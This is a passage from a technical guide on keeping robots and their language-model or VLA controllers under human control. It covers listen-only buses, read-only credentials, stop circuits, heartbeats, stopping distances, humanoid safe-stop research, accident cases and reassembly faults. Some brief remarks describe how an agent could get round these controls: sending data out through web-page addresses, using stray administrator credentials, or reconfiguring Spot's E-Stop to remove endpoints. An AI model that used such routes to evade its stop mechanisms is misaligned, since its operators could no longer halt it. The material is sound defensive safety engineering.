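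A firewall rule that blocks outgoing traffic costs less and gives a similar result from day to day, but an administrator can remove it, and so can a program that has taken over the administrator's account.

### Read-only credentials

A language-model agent often reaches a robot through a server, such as a fleet manager or a maintenance database. The simplest way to make the agent listen-only is to give it a read-only account. The server then rejects any attempt to write, regardless of what the agent's context contains or what compaction has removed from it.

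The restriction applies to the account, not to the agent. If the computer also holds an administrator's password in a settings file, or a browser in which the technician is still logged in, the agent may be able to use those instead. The agent needs its own computer account or a sealed environment containing only the restricted account's credential.

A read-only credential also restricts the agent only on the server that issued it. An agent with general internet access can still send a message by putting information in the address of a web page it requests. Even on the server that issued the credential, some requests that look like reading can have effects. For example, asking a camera for a picture may turn it towards the requested spot. The operator should check what each permitted request does to the robot.

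### A separate interlock for motor power

The measures so far restrict messages. When a device has to send messages, the operator can instead restrict what those messages do. The arm's controller, for example, has to query the drives to do its diagnostic work, and a controller that is allowed to query a drive can usually command it too.

In that case a key switch or a safety relay can control the drive's safe-torque-off input. The drive still receives and answers the controller's messages, but the joint doesn't respond, so this suits a wiring test in which the technician wants to see the setpoints arrive. Any load on the joint needs support first. Unlike a command-presence interlock on a learned controller, this method works whether or not a command is present and regardless of who wrote it.

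### Comparison of the measures

| Measure | What it blocks | Who can undo it | After a restart | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN mode bit | Frames, acknowledgements and error flags | Any software that can write to the register | Off until software sets it again | Order a transmission and watch from another device |
| Transceiver pin on a key switch | The same | Whoever has the key | Stays on | The same, then check that the device still receives |
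| Permanently silent interface | The same | Nobody, short of rewiring or replacing it | Stays on | The same |
| ROS 2 permissions | Publishing on topics and calling services that the file doesn't allow | Whoever has the signing key or controls the start-up settings | Stay on only if the start-up settings enforce them | Publish on a forbidden topic and check a subscriber |
| Inactive lifecycle node | Messages from its lifecycle publishers | The node itself, or any program that may change its state | Depends on the start-up script | Trigger a message and check a subscriber |
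| One-way link | All traffic in one direction | Somebody who changes the cabling | Stays on | Send from the receiving end and record at the other |
| Read-only credential | Writes to one server | The server's administrator | Stays on | Attempt a harmless write and check the server's data |
| Interlock on motor power | Torque, but no messages | Whoever has the key or controls the relay | Stays on if the switch stays open | Command a small movement and read the joint sensor |

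### Testing for silence

A status page that reads "listen-only: on" shows only that somebody requested the mode. To check whether the device stays silent, a technician has to order it to transmit and watch the bus from a second device.

The second device is necessary because a computer's log of its own bus traffic can mislead. When a program sends a frame, Linux by default also gives a copy to the other programs on the same computer, so that they see the same traffic as a separate device on the bus would. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *SocketCAN*, this copy should follow a successful transmission, but if the interface can't provide it, the kernel can make the copy. A frame in the local log is therefore weak evidence that anything reached the bus.

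On the reassembled arm, the test would go like this:

1. Take the power off the motors and choose an identifier that no device on the bus uses.
2. With listen-only off, order the laptop to send a frame with that identifier. The second device should record it.
3. Turn listen-only on and give the same order. The second device should record nothing.
4. Have the laptop's software try to turn the mode off, then give the order again.
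5. Restart the laptop and give the order before anyone changes a setting.
6. Check that the laptop still receives the arm's normal traffic.

Step 2 prevents a false pass, because a laptop with an unplugged cable would also send nothing in step 3. If the interface is permanently silent, the technician can use an ordinary one for step 2. CAN frames contain no sender address, so the technician identifies the laptop's frame by its unused identifier. Step 4 tests whether listen-only is enforced or only instructed. If a frame appears, the laptop's software can leave listen-only mode by itself, and the technician should treat the mode on this laptop as a convenience. Step 6 detects a device that went bus-off during the test.

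These steps detect frames but not acknowledgements, which look the same whichever device sends them. To test for acknowledgements, the technician can connect only a test sender and the laptop to the bus. If the laptop is silent, the sender's transmit error counter should climb to 128 and stay there. If the counter stays at zero, the laptop is acknowledging frames.

A technician needs a further test to check whether the laptop sends error flags. CSS Electronics set a receiver to 493,827 bits a second on a bus running at 500,000, and the receiver detected errors in the frames. The technician can set the laptop's bit rate slightly wrong in the same way while two other devices exchange frames on the workbench. The other two should continue without errors if the laptop is silent, so if their error counters rise, the laptop is sending error flags.

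A pass applies only to the hardware, software and settings tested. The technician should repeat the test after a driver update, a change of interface, or any repair that involved unplugging the bus.

### Paths, defaults and readers

A device that is silent on one connection can still send commands over another. The laptop that records the arm's CAN traffic is probably also on the workshop's Wi-Fi, where it may be able to send the wheeled base a speed command. The arm's main computer may have two CAN ports with only one in listen-only mode, or a gateway may copy messages from the network onto the bus. Testing only the silent port would miss these other routes. Before relying on listen-only mode, the technician should list every cable and radio on the device and either disconnect or test each one.

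Several defaults are a problem because they allow sending. Microchip's control bit resets to 0, National Instruments' property starts as false, and ROS 2 starts without security. A new replacement module will therefore usually transmit, even if the one it replaced was silent. Where designers have a choice, they can reverse this with a resistor that pulls the transceiver's pin to the silent level, which keeps the transmitter off until somebody deliberately enables it.

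Finally, people may act on what a silent device displays, and its record can be misleading. Suppose a technician records the controller on the workbench with a silent laptop and no other device. The log fills with thousands of copies of one setpoint. The controller is following the protocol, and it repeats the setpoint only because the laptop is silent. A technician who didn't know this might conclude that the controller is faulty, replace it, and then have to recommission the arm.

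## Stopping a robot that moves when it should not

Silencing a laptop keeps it from starting a movement, but the reassembled arm can still move unexpectedly because of a fault in its own controller, a misheard command or a setting left over from before the repair. Someone then has to stop the arm, and the methods differ mainly in how much of the robot must still work for the stop to succeed.

### Five ways to stop a robot

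A typed or spoken "stop" depends on more parts than other ways of stopping a robot. The words have to cross a network or reach a microphone, a program has to recognise them, and the controller, which may itself be faulty, has to respond. The messages that failed to stop the OpenClaw agent were sent this way.

A *software stop* goes to a separate program on the robot, which can halt the motors without involving the learned controller. The stop still depends on the tablet, the network and the robot's computer.

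A heartbeat stops the robot when the tablet's regular messages no longer arrive, so a flat battery, a crashed app or a broken radio link causes a stop without anybody pressing a button. But the app usually sends these messages automatically, so the heartbeat does not stop the robot when the operator has walked away, or when the robot is pushing over a shelf and the operator is still looking for the stop button.

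A hand-held *enabling switch* has three positions, and the robot can move only while somebody holds the switch in the middle one. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing hard, because a frightened person may do either. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes an accident with a demolition robot whose operator wore the remote control on his waist. He bumped it against the machine while reaching for a cable, and the machine moved and pinned him. If the remote had required a hand on an enabling switch, the bump alone would not have moved the machine. The switch is less useful for a robot that works alone all day, because someone would have to hold it the whole time.

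Of the ways to stop a robot, an *emergency-stop circuit* depends on the fewest parts. In its simplest form, pressing a button interrupts the current that holds two contactors closed. The contactors spring open and cut power to the drives, whatever the controller, the network or the learned model is doing.

### Spot's software stop

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* sets out the three steps behind Spot's software stop:

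1. *Configuration.* A client tells the robot exactly which endpoints to expect and how long each may stay silent. An endpoint is a program on a machine other than the robot, such as the operator's tablet.
2. *Registration.* Each endpoint signs on under the role that the configuration gives it.
3. *Check-in.* Each endpoint reports regularly and includes a stop level. "None" permits motor power but doesn't switch it on. "Settle then cut" makes the robot stop, sit down and then lose power. "Cut" removes power at once.

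The motors can have power only if every endpoint has registered, checked in with "none" and stayed within its time limit. If the technician and a colleague each have an endpoint on a tablet, either person can stop the robot alone, and a fault in either tablet can also stop it.

Each reply from the robot contains a number, and the next check-in has to return it with every binary digit flipped, so that 0110 becomes 1001. A wrong answer doesn't reset the timer, so a faulty network device that repeats an old message can't keep the robot moving. Because the rule is public, a correct answer shows that a program is running but not who is running it.

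How much protection this gives depends on the settings. The endpoint that the robot's firmware verifies can have a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours, which is far too long for a heartbeat. Since version 3.3 of the software, Spot can also run without the service. A program with permission to change the configuration could switch to one with no endpoints while the motors are off and then start the robot. An operator who wants the stop to work reliably on a robot controlled by a language-model agent has to deny the agent that permission.

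### Graded actions for lost contact

The E-Stop service leads to the same result whether the link has failed for a moment or for good. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* describes a later system in which a client gives the robot a *policy*, a list of actions with a time for each. The robot starts a timer, resets it at every check-in and carries out each action when its time comes. The documentation's example has four:

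| Time without contact | Action |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Record the event |
| 15 seconds | Begin AutoReturn, which sends the robot back the way it came |
| 25 seconds | Turn off motor power |
| 60 seconds | Turn off the robot |

This policy suits a robot that inspects a tunnel, where walking back often restores the link. It is bad for a technician working beside the robot, because the robot starts moving after 15 seconds without contact. It also doesn't stop the robot during those 15 seconds. A robot with a long-running command could cover 22.5 metres in that time at 1.5 m/s, so the operator also needs movement commands that expire.

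A policy can disappear during a handover. If a client ties its policy to lease 6 and the robot then issues lease 7, the robot deletes the policy and the new owner has to add another. Clients can also remove policies, including those the robot creates automatically when an endpoint registers or a client acquires a lease. Keepalive therefore guards against a lost link but not against a program that has permission to edit its policies. The service left its test phase in version 4.1.0, and Spot, its tablet and the fleet software Orbit now use it, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes*.

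### Stopping distance

A robot travels at full speed until the stop takes effect, and then it needs room to brake. If $v$ is its speed, $t$ the delay and $a$ the braking rate, the distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the robot travels 0.75 metres before it brakes and 0.56 metres while braking, about 1.3 metres in all. If the link fails and the robot brakes only when a 3-second heartbeat timeout runs out, it travels 4.5 metres before it brakes and about 5.1 metres in all.

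Braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 8 m/s, with the same half-second delay and braking, a robot would need 20 metres of clear track to stop. OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports that a robot hit the barrier at the end of the 100-metre final and caught fire at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing on 26 August 2026.

People also walk towards robots. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, worked through the standard calculation for a Unitree G1, a humanoid that carried small cubes between two stations. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it, covered the open side of the cell. The standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between curtain and hazard as

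$$S = KT + C,$$

where $K$ is 1.6 m/s for a walking person, $T$ is the total time the machine takes to stop, and $C$ allows for how far a hand can reach through before the beams detect it.

Ding and colleagues put the worst case for $T$ at about 1.1 seconds, of which the robot's stopping movement takes up to 1.0. That makes $KT$ about 1.8 metres. But the 1.1 seconds seems to count the wireless message at its measured delay of 39 milliseconds. If the message takes the full 192 milliseconds that the heartbeat allows, the total is about 1.27 seconds, and in the team's lost-contact tests the robot took up to 1.3. At 1.3 seconds, the distance is about 2.1 metres before adding $C$, and the cell is only 3 by 1.5 metres. The distance must be greater still if the robot is walking towards the curtain.

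### Choosing a timeout

As with a command's expiry time, a shorter timeout reduces the distance but causes more false stops. Suppose a tablet sends a heartbeat every 0.1 seconds to a robot moving at 1.5 m/s, and the network loses messages at random:

| Timeout | Stopping distance | False stops if 1% of messages are lost | False stops if 10% are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 1.0 m | One in 28 hours | 32 an hour |
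| 0.5 s | 1.3 m | One in 32 years | One in 3 hours |
| 1.0 s | 2.1 m | Practically none | One in 35 years |
| 3.0 s | 5.1 m | Practically none | Practically none |

On these assumptions, hardly anyone would need a three-second timeout, but real networks lose messages in bursts. If a metal rack blocks the signal for 0.8 seconds each time the robot passes, a half-second timeout stops the robot on every pass, even if the network loses few messages on average. The operator should therefore base the timeout on the longest gaps in a normal week rather than on the average loss.

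False stops are also a safety problem, because people who have to restart a robot 32 times an hour will look for the setting that turns the heartbeat off. One remedy is to improve the network. Ding and colleagues were able to use a tighter limit by keeping their robot within range of a single wireless access point, which avoided the delay of switching between access points. Another remedy is to slow the robot down. With a three-second timeout, it would have to slow from 1.5 to about 0.42 m/s to stop within 1.3 metres.

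How early to intervene depends partly on the type of stop. A brief hold causes little disruption if the alarm is false, so it can come early, while a shutdown that takes minutes to undo should come later.

### When the robot has to balance

Cutting power with contactors is the way to stop a walking robot that depends least on the robot's own software, but it also makes the robot fall. The humanoid cell that Ding and colleagues built for Siemens therefore has no contactors. When someone crosses the light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends the robot a wireless message, and software on the robot commands its walking controller to come to a balanced standstill.

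The robot also stopped when it lost contact. The team interrupted communication in four ways, such as switching off the access point or disconnecting an antenna, and tested each three times. The robot reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes in twelve trials are encouraging but compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%.

In the Siemens reference design for a conventional emergency stop, which Ding and colleagues use for comparison, the whole chain from button to contactors is expected to have 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 136 million hours. The humanoid's chain has no such figure, because nobody has established how often its balancing software fails. The software also runs on an ordinary computer without a safety rating. Stopping the robot more abruptly doesn't help, because that can tip it over, and a robot with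 one foot in the air has to finish its step before it can stop.

Some researchers have therefore studied which positions a humanoid can stop safely from. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) recorded a G1 as it took an object from a conveyor and carried it away. They replayed moments from the recordings in simulation, triggered a stop at each, and noted whether the robot reached a stable stance without falling or hitting anything. They then trained a neural network to predict the outcome.

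Stops were riskiest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. The stopping routine moves the arms to a default posture regardless of what is around them, so in most of the simulated failures the upper body hit something while the legs stood still. An operator who presses "stop" because the robot is too close to a table may make its arms move again beside that table.

On five new runs with the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the moments from which a stop would fail, but it also flagged 30% of the safe ones. In simulation, a stricter setting recognised 99.38% and flagged about 38% of the safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that a rate above 99% meets the risk reduction required by SIL 2, a reliability grade for safety functions. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier study, write that a monitor of this kind doesn't by itself provide evidence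 fit for certification. The second view is more convincing, because accuracy on simulated samples is not a failure rate for a whole safety system, and because another version of the monitor recognised only 74.7% of the dangerous moments when the simulated floor had more friction than usual.

The stopping routine can also improve. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) reports that a learned routine brought a simulated G1 to a stable stance from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recorded human movement. It failed from about 6,500. Many of the starting states may be more extreme than anything a warehouse robot does, but the routine is still far less reliable than a pair of contactors.

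Certified stops have also come up in a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, alleges that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He also alleges that he had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop, according to DDG's summary of the complaint.

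### Releasing a stop

An emergency-stop button usually stays down after someone presses it, because a machine that starts again as soon as the stop is released may injure the person the stop protected. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires that releasing the button be a deliberate act and that it permit a restart without causing one. Someone has to inspect the machine before the reset. Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine* adds that a person may reset the stop only at the button where it began, so nobody can reset it from a control room, where they can't see whether a colleague is still inside the machine.

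iTeh Standards' *EN ISO 13850:2015* also requires an emergency stop to take a single human action, work at all times and override every other function, but it must not block the release of a trapped person. The machine's designer uses a risk assessment to choose between stop categories 0 and 1. An emergency stop supplements guards and light curtains but doesn't replace them.

ISO 10218:2025 also provides for stops used in ordinary work beside people, such as the *safety-rated monitored stop*, in which the robot stays powered but still while a safety function checks that it does not move. Like the other standards that leave out balancing robots, ISO 10218:2025 suits the reassembled arm but not a humanoid.

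Two deaths show why restarting needs its own rules. In one case, which Washington State investigators examined and CDC describes, a worker apparently tried to remove a piece of plastic from the forks of a driverless vehicle without putting it into emergency stop. The vehicle had stopped only because the plastic was in the way, so when he removed it, the vehicle resumed by itself and the forks came down on him.

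In the other case, on 2 December 2024, the restart was manual. An 18-year-old entered a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the robot stopped. A coworker who didn't know he was inside reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him (SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*). A manual reset protects people only if the person doing it can see the whole enclosure, or if the person inside has a lock or key that prevents the reset.

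Software settings can also undo the rule against restarting when someone releases the emergency stop. In Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, the block on restarting applies only while the automatic-reset parameter is off. The switch maker IDEC notes that ISO 13850 covers intended resets but has no requirement to prevent unintended ones, and IDEC considers such prevention important in practice.

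After an emergency stop cuts power to the reassembled arm's drives, its vision-language-action (VLA) model may keep predicting movements. The joints may also sag, and a joint controller that still holds the old target would then jerk the arm back to it when power returns. After the stop, the software should therefore discard all earlier commands and set each joint's target to its present angle. The operator then releases the button, restores power and sends a new command as three separate steps.

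### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In most of the published cases, people ended the movement by holding the robot, switching it off or both.

In early 2026, a dancing humanoid knocked chopsticks and sauces off a table at a Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino, California. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) reports that, according to an employee, somebody had accidentally set off a more vigorous dance. One worker grabbed the robot from behind while trying to open its control app. Two more joined in, and all three had to duck to avoid its arms. The robot kept marching while they held it and froze only when the staff deactivated it, according to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*. The robot may have been following its software's commands exactly, but the staff had no stop that one person could reach in a second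 without looking at a phone.

The link to the operator can also fail first. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid reportedly lost its remote connection, fell on its back and thrashed its arms and legs. Several engineers tried to hold it down and struggled to switch it off (NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026)). If the connection did fail, a heartbeat set to trigger a suitable action when the signal stopped should have ended the movement. This account rests on videos and social-media posts, which don't show whether the robot had such a heartbeat.

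During a test in China in 2025, a Unitree H1 knocked over the computer that controlled it, and only a complete power shutdown stopped the robot, according to OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025). A stop button on that computer's screen would have fallen with it. The OECD's AI-generated summary attributes the movement to badly tuned software that was trying to rebalance the robot. heise's *Malfunction* describes a coding error as likely and adds that the engineers had apparently not secured the test area well enough. If the balancing software was at fault, grabbing such a robot could make its movements worse, because the software would try to correct for each pull.

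Staff also stepped in when an H1 lunged at a spectator at a Tianjin festival in February 2025. OODA Loop's *Tianjin Robot Incident Raises Alarm Over Public Safety and Robotics* credits them with preventing injuries. In a Russian electronics store, a humanoid kicked and punched after a customer pushed it, and several employees had to restrain and deactivate it (OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026), another AI-generated summary).

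During a performance at a university in Xi'an, a robot pulled a student into an embrace. Staff separated them, and she was unhurt. The company that supplied the robot blamed possible interference from drones (Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*). Gao Huan, a researcher at Chongqing Normal University, thought the more important question was why the robot could still touch anyone after it began behaving abnormally. Keeping the robot farther from people would have helped more than a faster stop, because a robot within arm's reach can make contact before anybody presses a button.

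None of these reports describes a spoken order, an app or a heartbeat stopping the robot. Such measures may still work often, since a robot that stops at the first press of a button doesn't make the news. But cutting the power worked where the reports mention it, while holding the robot mostly gained time and exposed more people to its arms. At a public show, one attendant should therefore carry a wireless stop and stand outside the robot's reach. The attendant should test the stop before the audience arrives, with the robot moving and the room's other radios switched on.

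## How reassembly can break human control

A robot's stops, leases and expiry times work only if its parts are connected the way the designers intended. A repair can change the connections without damaging any part. On a reassembled arm, for example, joint 2 may turn down when an authorised operator orders it up, even though every cable is sound.

### Faults and their signs

| Fault | Example on the arm | What the operator notices |
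|---|---|---|
| Swapped cables | Joints 2 and 3 exchange connections | A command for joint 2 moves joint 3 |
| Reversed motor cable, or a sensor fitted the wrong way round | Joint 2 turns down on an "up" signal, or its angle reading falls as it rises | The joint speeds away from its target |
| Lost calibration | The stored zero for joint 4 is 3 degrees off | The screen shows the right angle, but the gripper misses |
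| Settings restored to defaults | The base's speed limit returns to the factory value | Often nothing, until somebody relies on the setting |
| Mismatched firmware | A new drive assumes a different angle sensor | Movements are too large or too small, or the drive rejects commands |
| Replaced learned model | The computer loads another version of the VLA | Ordinary tasks may look normal while unusual inputs get new responses |

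The symptoms of a cable swap depend on which cables the technician swapped. If the technician swapped both the motor and sensor cables of joints 2 and 3, the arm moves smoothly, but a command to one joint moves the other. If the technician swapped only the motor cables, each controller moves a joint that its own sensor doesn't measure. The controller for joint 2 detects an error and turns joint 3. This doesn't reduce the error, so it keeps turning joint 3. Meanwhile, the controller for joint 3 detects that its joint has moved and turns joint 2 to correct this. The two controllers can then push both joints further and further from their targets.

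Lost calibration is harder to notice because the arm still moves smoothly and in the right direction. If the joint's zero is 3 degrees off, a gripper 0.8 metres from the joint ends up about 4 cm from its target, while the controller reports that it has reached the target exactly. The joint's software limits shift by the same 3 degrees, so a limit that used to stop the arm just short of a shelf may now let it hit the shelf.

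Mismatched firmware can change the scale of a movement. Suppose a replacement drive is configured for an angle sensor that produces 16,384 counts per turn, but the arm's sensor produces 4,096. When the operator commands 5 degrees, the drive turns the joint until the sensor has produced about 228 counts, which is 20 degrees on this arm.

Restored defaults may cause no visible change for weeks. If the workshop had limited the base to 0.3 m/s and the factory limit is 1.5 m/s, the base behaves as before until a program requests more than 0.3 m/s. A reset heartbeat timeout, listen-only bit or permissions file can also go unnoticed, because these settings matter only when something else has gone wrong.

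A replacement learned model can pass the same demonstration as the old one and still differ in how well it keeps still. The GR00T checkpoints that Jang and colleagues trained with different seeds differed in this way. Even an unchanged model can behave differently after a repair. For example, if a technician refits the camera at a slightly different angle, the VLA receives images unlike those it was trained on.

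### Why a reversed sign is dangerous

A joint controller works by *feedback*. It measures the error $x$, which is how far the joint is from its target, and moves the joint to reduce that error. In the simplest version, the joint's speed is proportional to the error:

$$x' = -kx, \qquad x(t) = x_0 e^{-kt}.$$

Here $x'$ is the rate at which the error changes, $x_0$ is the error at the start, and $k$ sets how strongly the controller responds. At $k = 2$ per second, an error of 1 degree shrinks to about 0.14 degrees in one second.

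If either the motor or the sensor is reversed, the same controller pushes the joint away from the target:

$$x' = +kx, \qquad x(t) = x_0 e^{kt}.$$

An error of 1 degree now grows to about 7.4 degrees in 1 second and 20 degrees in 1.5 seconds. By then a gripper 0.8 metres from the joint has moved about 27 cm, and the operator may only just have reached the stop button. A real motor can't keep accelerating like this, so the joint eventually reaches its top speed and stays there until it hits something or loses power.

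Starting closer to the target gains little time, because an error of 0.1 degrees grows to 1 degree in only 1.15 seconds. A more responsive controller, which is normally better, makes the fault worse. At $k = 10$ per second, the error grows from 1 degree to 7.4 degrees in 0.2 seconds.

The fault also affects holding, one of the passive states, because a hold is a feedback loop with the present position as its target. If the operator cancels the movement and the controller switches to a hold, the reversed joint keeps running away, because even a slight sag under the arm's weight creates enough error to drive it. A category 2 stop fails for the same reason, as does a heartbeat whose preset action is to hold. Cutting the motor's torque stops the motor from driving the joint, whatever the sign, though someone then has to deal with the load.

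A reversal is milder when a person steers the joint by joystick and no controller corrects its position. The joint moves the wrong way at the commanded speed and stops when the person lets go. But if the person pushes the joystick harder in the original direction to correct the motion, they create another feedback loop with the wrong sign.

If a technician reverses both the motor and the sensor, the two errors cancel inside the control loop. The joint moves smoothly but stops at the mirror image of the commanded position. An order to go to +20 degrees takes it to −20, while the screen shows +20. Somebody has to look at the arm itself to discover the fault.

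### Vega flight VV17

The two reversals described here happened on a rocket and an aircraft, not on robots. They are useful examples because the investigations into them are public and detailed, and both machines, like the arm, use actuators to turn commands into movement.

Vega, a European rocket, took off in November 2020 with a Spanish and a French satellite. The first three stages worked normally, but after the upper stage ignited eight minutes into the flight, the rocket left its planned path and went out of control. The launch operator, Arianespace, had a likely explanation in less than a day, according to SpaceNews. Engineers concluded that somebody had inverted the cables to the actuators that tilt the upper stage's nozzle, so the nozzle moved the wrong way when the guidance system sent commands (quoted in Main Engine Cut Off's *Vega Failure Traced to Inverted Cables*, 2020). When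 a guidance system tries to correct a small deviation with a reversed nozzle, it makes the deviation larger, as in the equation with the plus sign.

An independent commission confirmed the cause within a month. ESA's *Loss of Vega flight VV17* (2020) reports the commission's finding that a misleading assembly procedure led to the inverted connections, which the checks between assembly and final acceptance didn't detect. The commission found no flaw in the design's qualification.

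The checks missed the inversion because of what ESA called "some inconsistencies between specific requirements and prescribed controls". In other words, the tests technicians were told to run didn't fully match what the rocket had to do. For example, a requirement might specify which way a nozzle must tilt, while the test confirms only that it tilts. ESA's announcement doesn't say whether this was the mismatch on VV17.

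This fault happened during original assembly rather than repair, but a technician reconnecting a robot's joints can make the same mistake. ESA's account suggests it might not have been an isolated error. The commission recommended extra inspections and tests on the next two Vega rockets, whose hardware was already partly or wholly built.

### Air Astana flight 1388

On 11 November 2018, an Embraer 190 belonging to Air Astana took off from Alverca, near Lisbon, with six people on board for its first flight after more than a month of heavy maintenance. GPIAAF, Portugal's accident investigation agency, published its *Final Report E190 manoeuvring NE of Lisbon Portugal, 11 Nov 2018* in 2020, and SKYbrary summarises it in detail in *E190, manoeuvring, northeast of Lisbon Portugal 2018*.

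The pilots couldn't engage the autopilot and realised almost at once that the aircraft wasn't responding normally. They declared an emergency just over a minute after take-off. FlightGlobal reported that flight data show the aircraft rolled more than 90 degrees to the left while the pilot's control was turned hard to the right. The ailerons, the surfaces on the wings that make an aircraft roll, were moving the wrong way, so a pilot's natural response to a roll made it worse.

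The crew considered landing in the sea but couldn't hold a course towards it. They switched the flight controls to a simpler mode, in which the surfaces followed the pilots' inputs directly. This helped somewhat but couldn't correct the ailerons, because the reversal was in the mechanical cables. The crew identified the problem by asking passengers to watch the ailerons from the cabin and comparing their reports with the movements of the control column. After that they rolled the aircraft as little as possible. Two Portuguese fighter jets guided them to an airport with better weather, where they landed on the third attempt after almost two hours in the air. One person had a minor injury, and the aircraft was too badly damaged to be worth repairing.

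The aileron cables were crossed in both wings. The maintenance company, OGMA, had been rerouting them on the manufacturer's instructions. The new route removed a feature that had kept the cables apart, and the investigators found that this made the maintenance instructions harder to understand. Aerossurance's *ERJ-190 Flying Control Rigging Error*, which quotes the final report at length, adds that some of the manual's drawings showed the same components in mirror image. Staff without relevant experience then reconnected the cables temporarily while the team worked on another job. A few days later, experienced staff replaced the cables with new ones but kept them crossed.

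Several chances to detect the fault followed:

- *The test after installation.* The instructions required an immediate test of the ailerons, but the aircraft had no electrical power, so the technicians postponed it.
- *Eleven days of troubleshooting.* Once the aircraft had power, a warning appeared that its flight controls were not ready for service. Technicians and the manufacturer concentrated on clearing the warning. They moved the ailerons several times, but nobody noticed that the direction was wrong.
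- *Independent inspection.* A second qualified person should have checked the work separately. None of the technicians whom the investigators interviewed understood the purpose of this procedure, and the two shift leaders signed off most of the critical tasks themselves.
- *The pilots' check.* The crew moved the controls before take-off, as pilots always do, and missed the reversal. Investigators suggested that routine and expectation were to blame, according to FlightGlobal.

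The warning distracted from the crossed aileron cables, which later tests showed would not have triggered it on their own. It disappeared on the day of the flight, after the technicians had replaced a last component, loaded software and restarted the system several times. The aircraft then took off with its ailerons still reversed. A technician working on a robot can make the same mistake by assuming that the joints are connected correctly because there are no error messages. A drive that can detect a broken wire may still be unable to detect which direction is "up".

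The investigators also criticised the design because it allowed someone to connect the cables the wrong way round. The manufacturer later revised its instructions so that technicians no longer have to remove both cables at the same time. Robot makers can prevent some similar mistakes by giving each joint a connector that fits only one socket.

These cases show that a reversal can get through many checks in industries that take checking seriously. We would need a count of reassembly faults to know how often this happens to robots, but the available accident statistics instead record what people were doing when a robot hurt them.

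### Injuries during maintenance and set-up

Layne (2023) searched a national register of deaths at work for *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* and found 41 that involved robots. The descriptions of 24 deaths (59%) mention maintenance. Of these 24 descriptions, 17 give the type of work, and in 12 of those the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In 32 of the 41 cases, the robot hit or caught the person while moving under its own power.

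The 59% is a lower bound, because some descriptions are too short to show what the person was doing. Maintenance appears in 8 of the 19 cases up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that. Layne suggests that better records may explain part of the difference, in which case the later share, 73%, may be more accurate. The total of 41 is probably also too low, since the search found only descriptions that contained certain keywords.

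Nonfatal injuries are more common, so studies of them can use larger samples. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, examined 369 robot accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019. They found that 43% happened during maintenance, 11% during installation or preparation and 46% during operation.

The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies define maintenance differently. Layne counts clearing a jam as maintenance, while Lee and colleagues classify accidents that happen while someone is removing foreign material from a running robot as operation accidents. Under Layne's definition, the Korean share for maintenance would probably be higher than 43%.

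The largest of these studies has less information about maintenance. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 injury claims, most of them minor. They classified the robot as powered in 522 cases and unpowered in 202, and couldn't tell in the other 352. So at least 19% of the injuries happened with the power off. This fits the range of injuries, which included strained backs and falls as well as blows from a moving arm. Industrial machinery mechanics filed 56 of the claims, but the job title isn't enough to tell whether they were repairing a robot at the time.

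More structured and detailed accident descriptions would help, and *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* called for them after analysing 77 robot accidents from US severe-injury reports for 2015 to 2022.

All of these figures are counts rather than rates, so they can't show how much more dangerous maintenance is than ordinary work. If maintenance accounted for 43% of accidents but only 5% of the hours people spend near robots, an hour of maintenance would be about 14 times as dangerous as an hour of other work. If it accounted for half of those hours, it would be slightly safer than other work. The first assumption seems more realistic for a robot that normally works behind a fence, but less so for one that shares a bench with people all day.

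The figures also provide little evidence about faulty reassembly. In the cases Layne describes individually, the robots seem to have followed their normal programs while someone was within reach. One worker tripped a light sensor by accident, and another was on top of a robot looking for tools when it began its next cycle. A correctly assembled robot can kill someone this way. But the data do show that people are often close to robots during maintenance and that the motors often have power then. A reversed joint is especially dangerous in those conditions, because a technician who knows which way the arm should move may be standing on the side that looks safe.

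### What an earlier record is worth

A robot's years of reliable work before a repair don't show that it will work reliably afterward, because the repair may have changed its connections, settings or software. If an arm ran for 1,000 hours without a runaway joint, that is good evidence that its design was sound and its cables were in the right sockets during those hours, but not that the technician put them back correctly.

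Suppose the repair involved 12 connections, a motor and a sensor cable for each of the six joints, and the technician gets each one right 99% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong connection is

$$1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 11\%.$$

This figure would be the same whether the arm had run for 1,000 hours before the repair or for 10. The record still counts for the parts that nobody touched. If the technician replaced only the gripper, years of smooth movement remain good evidence about joint 2, provided the work didn't disturb the joint's cable or reset its settings.

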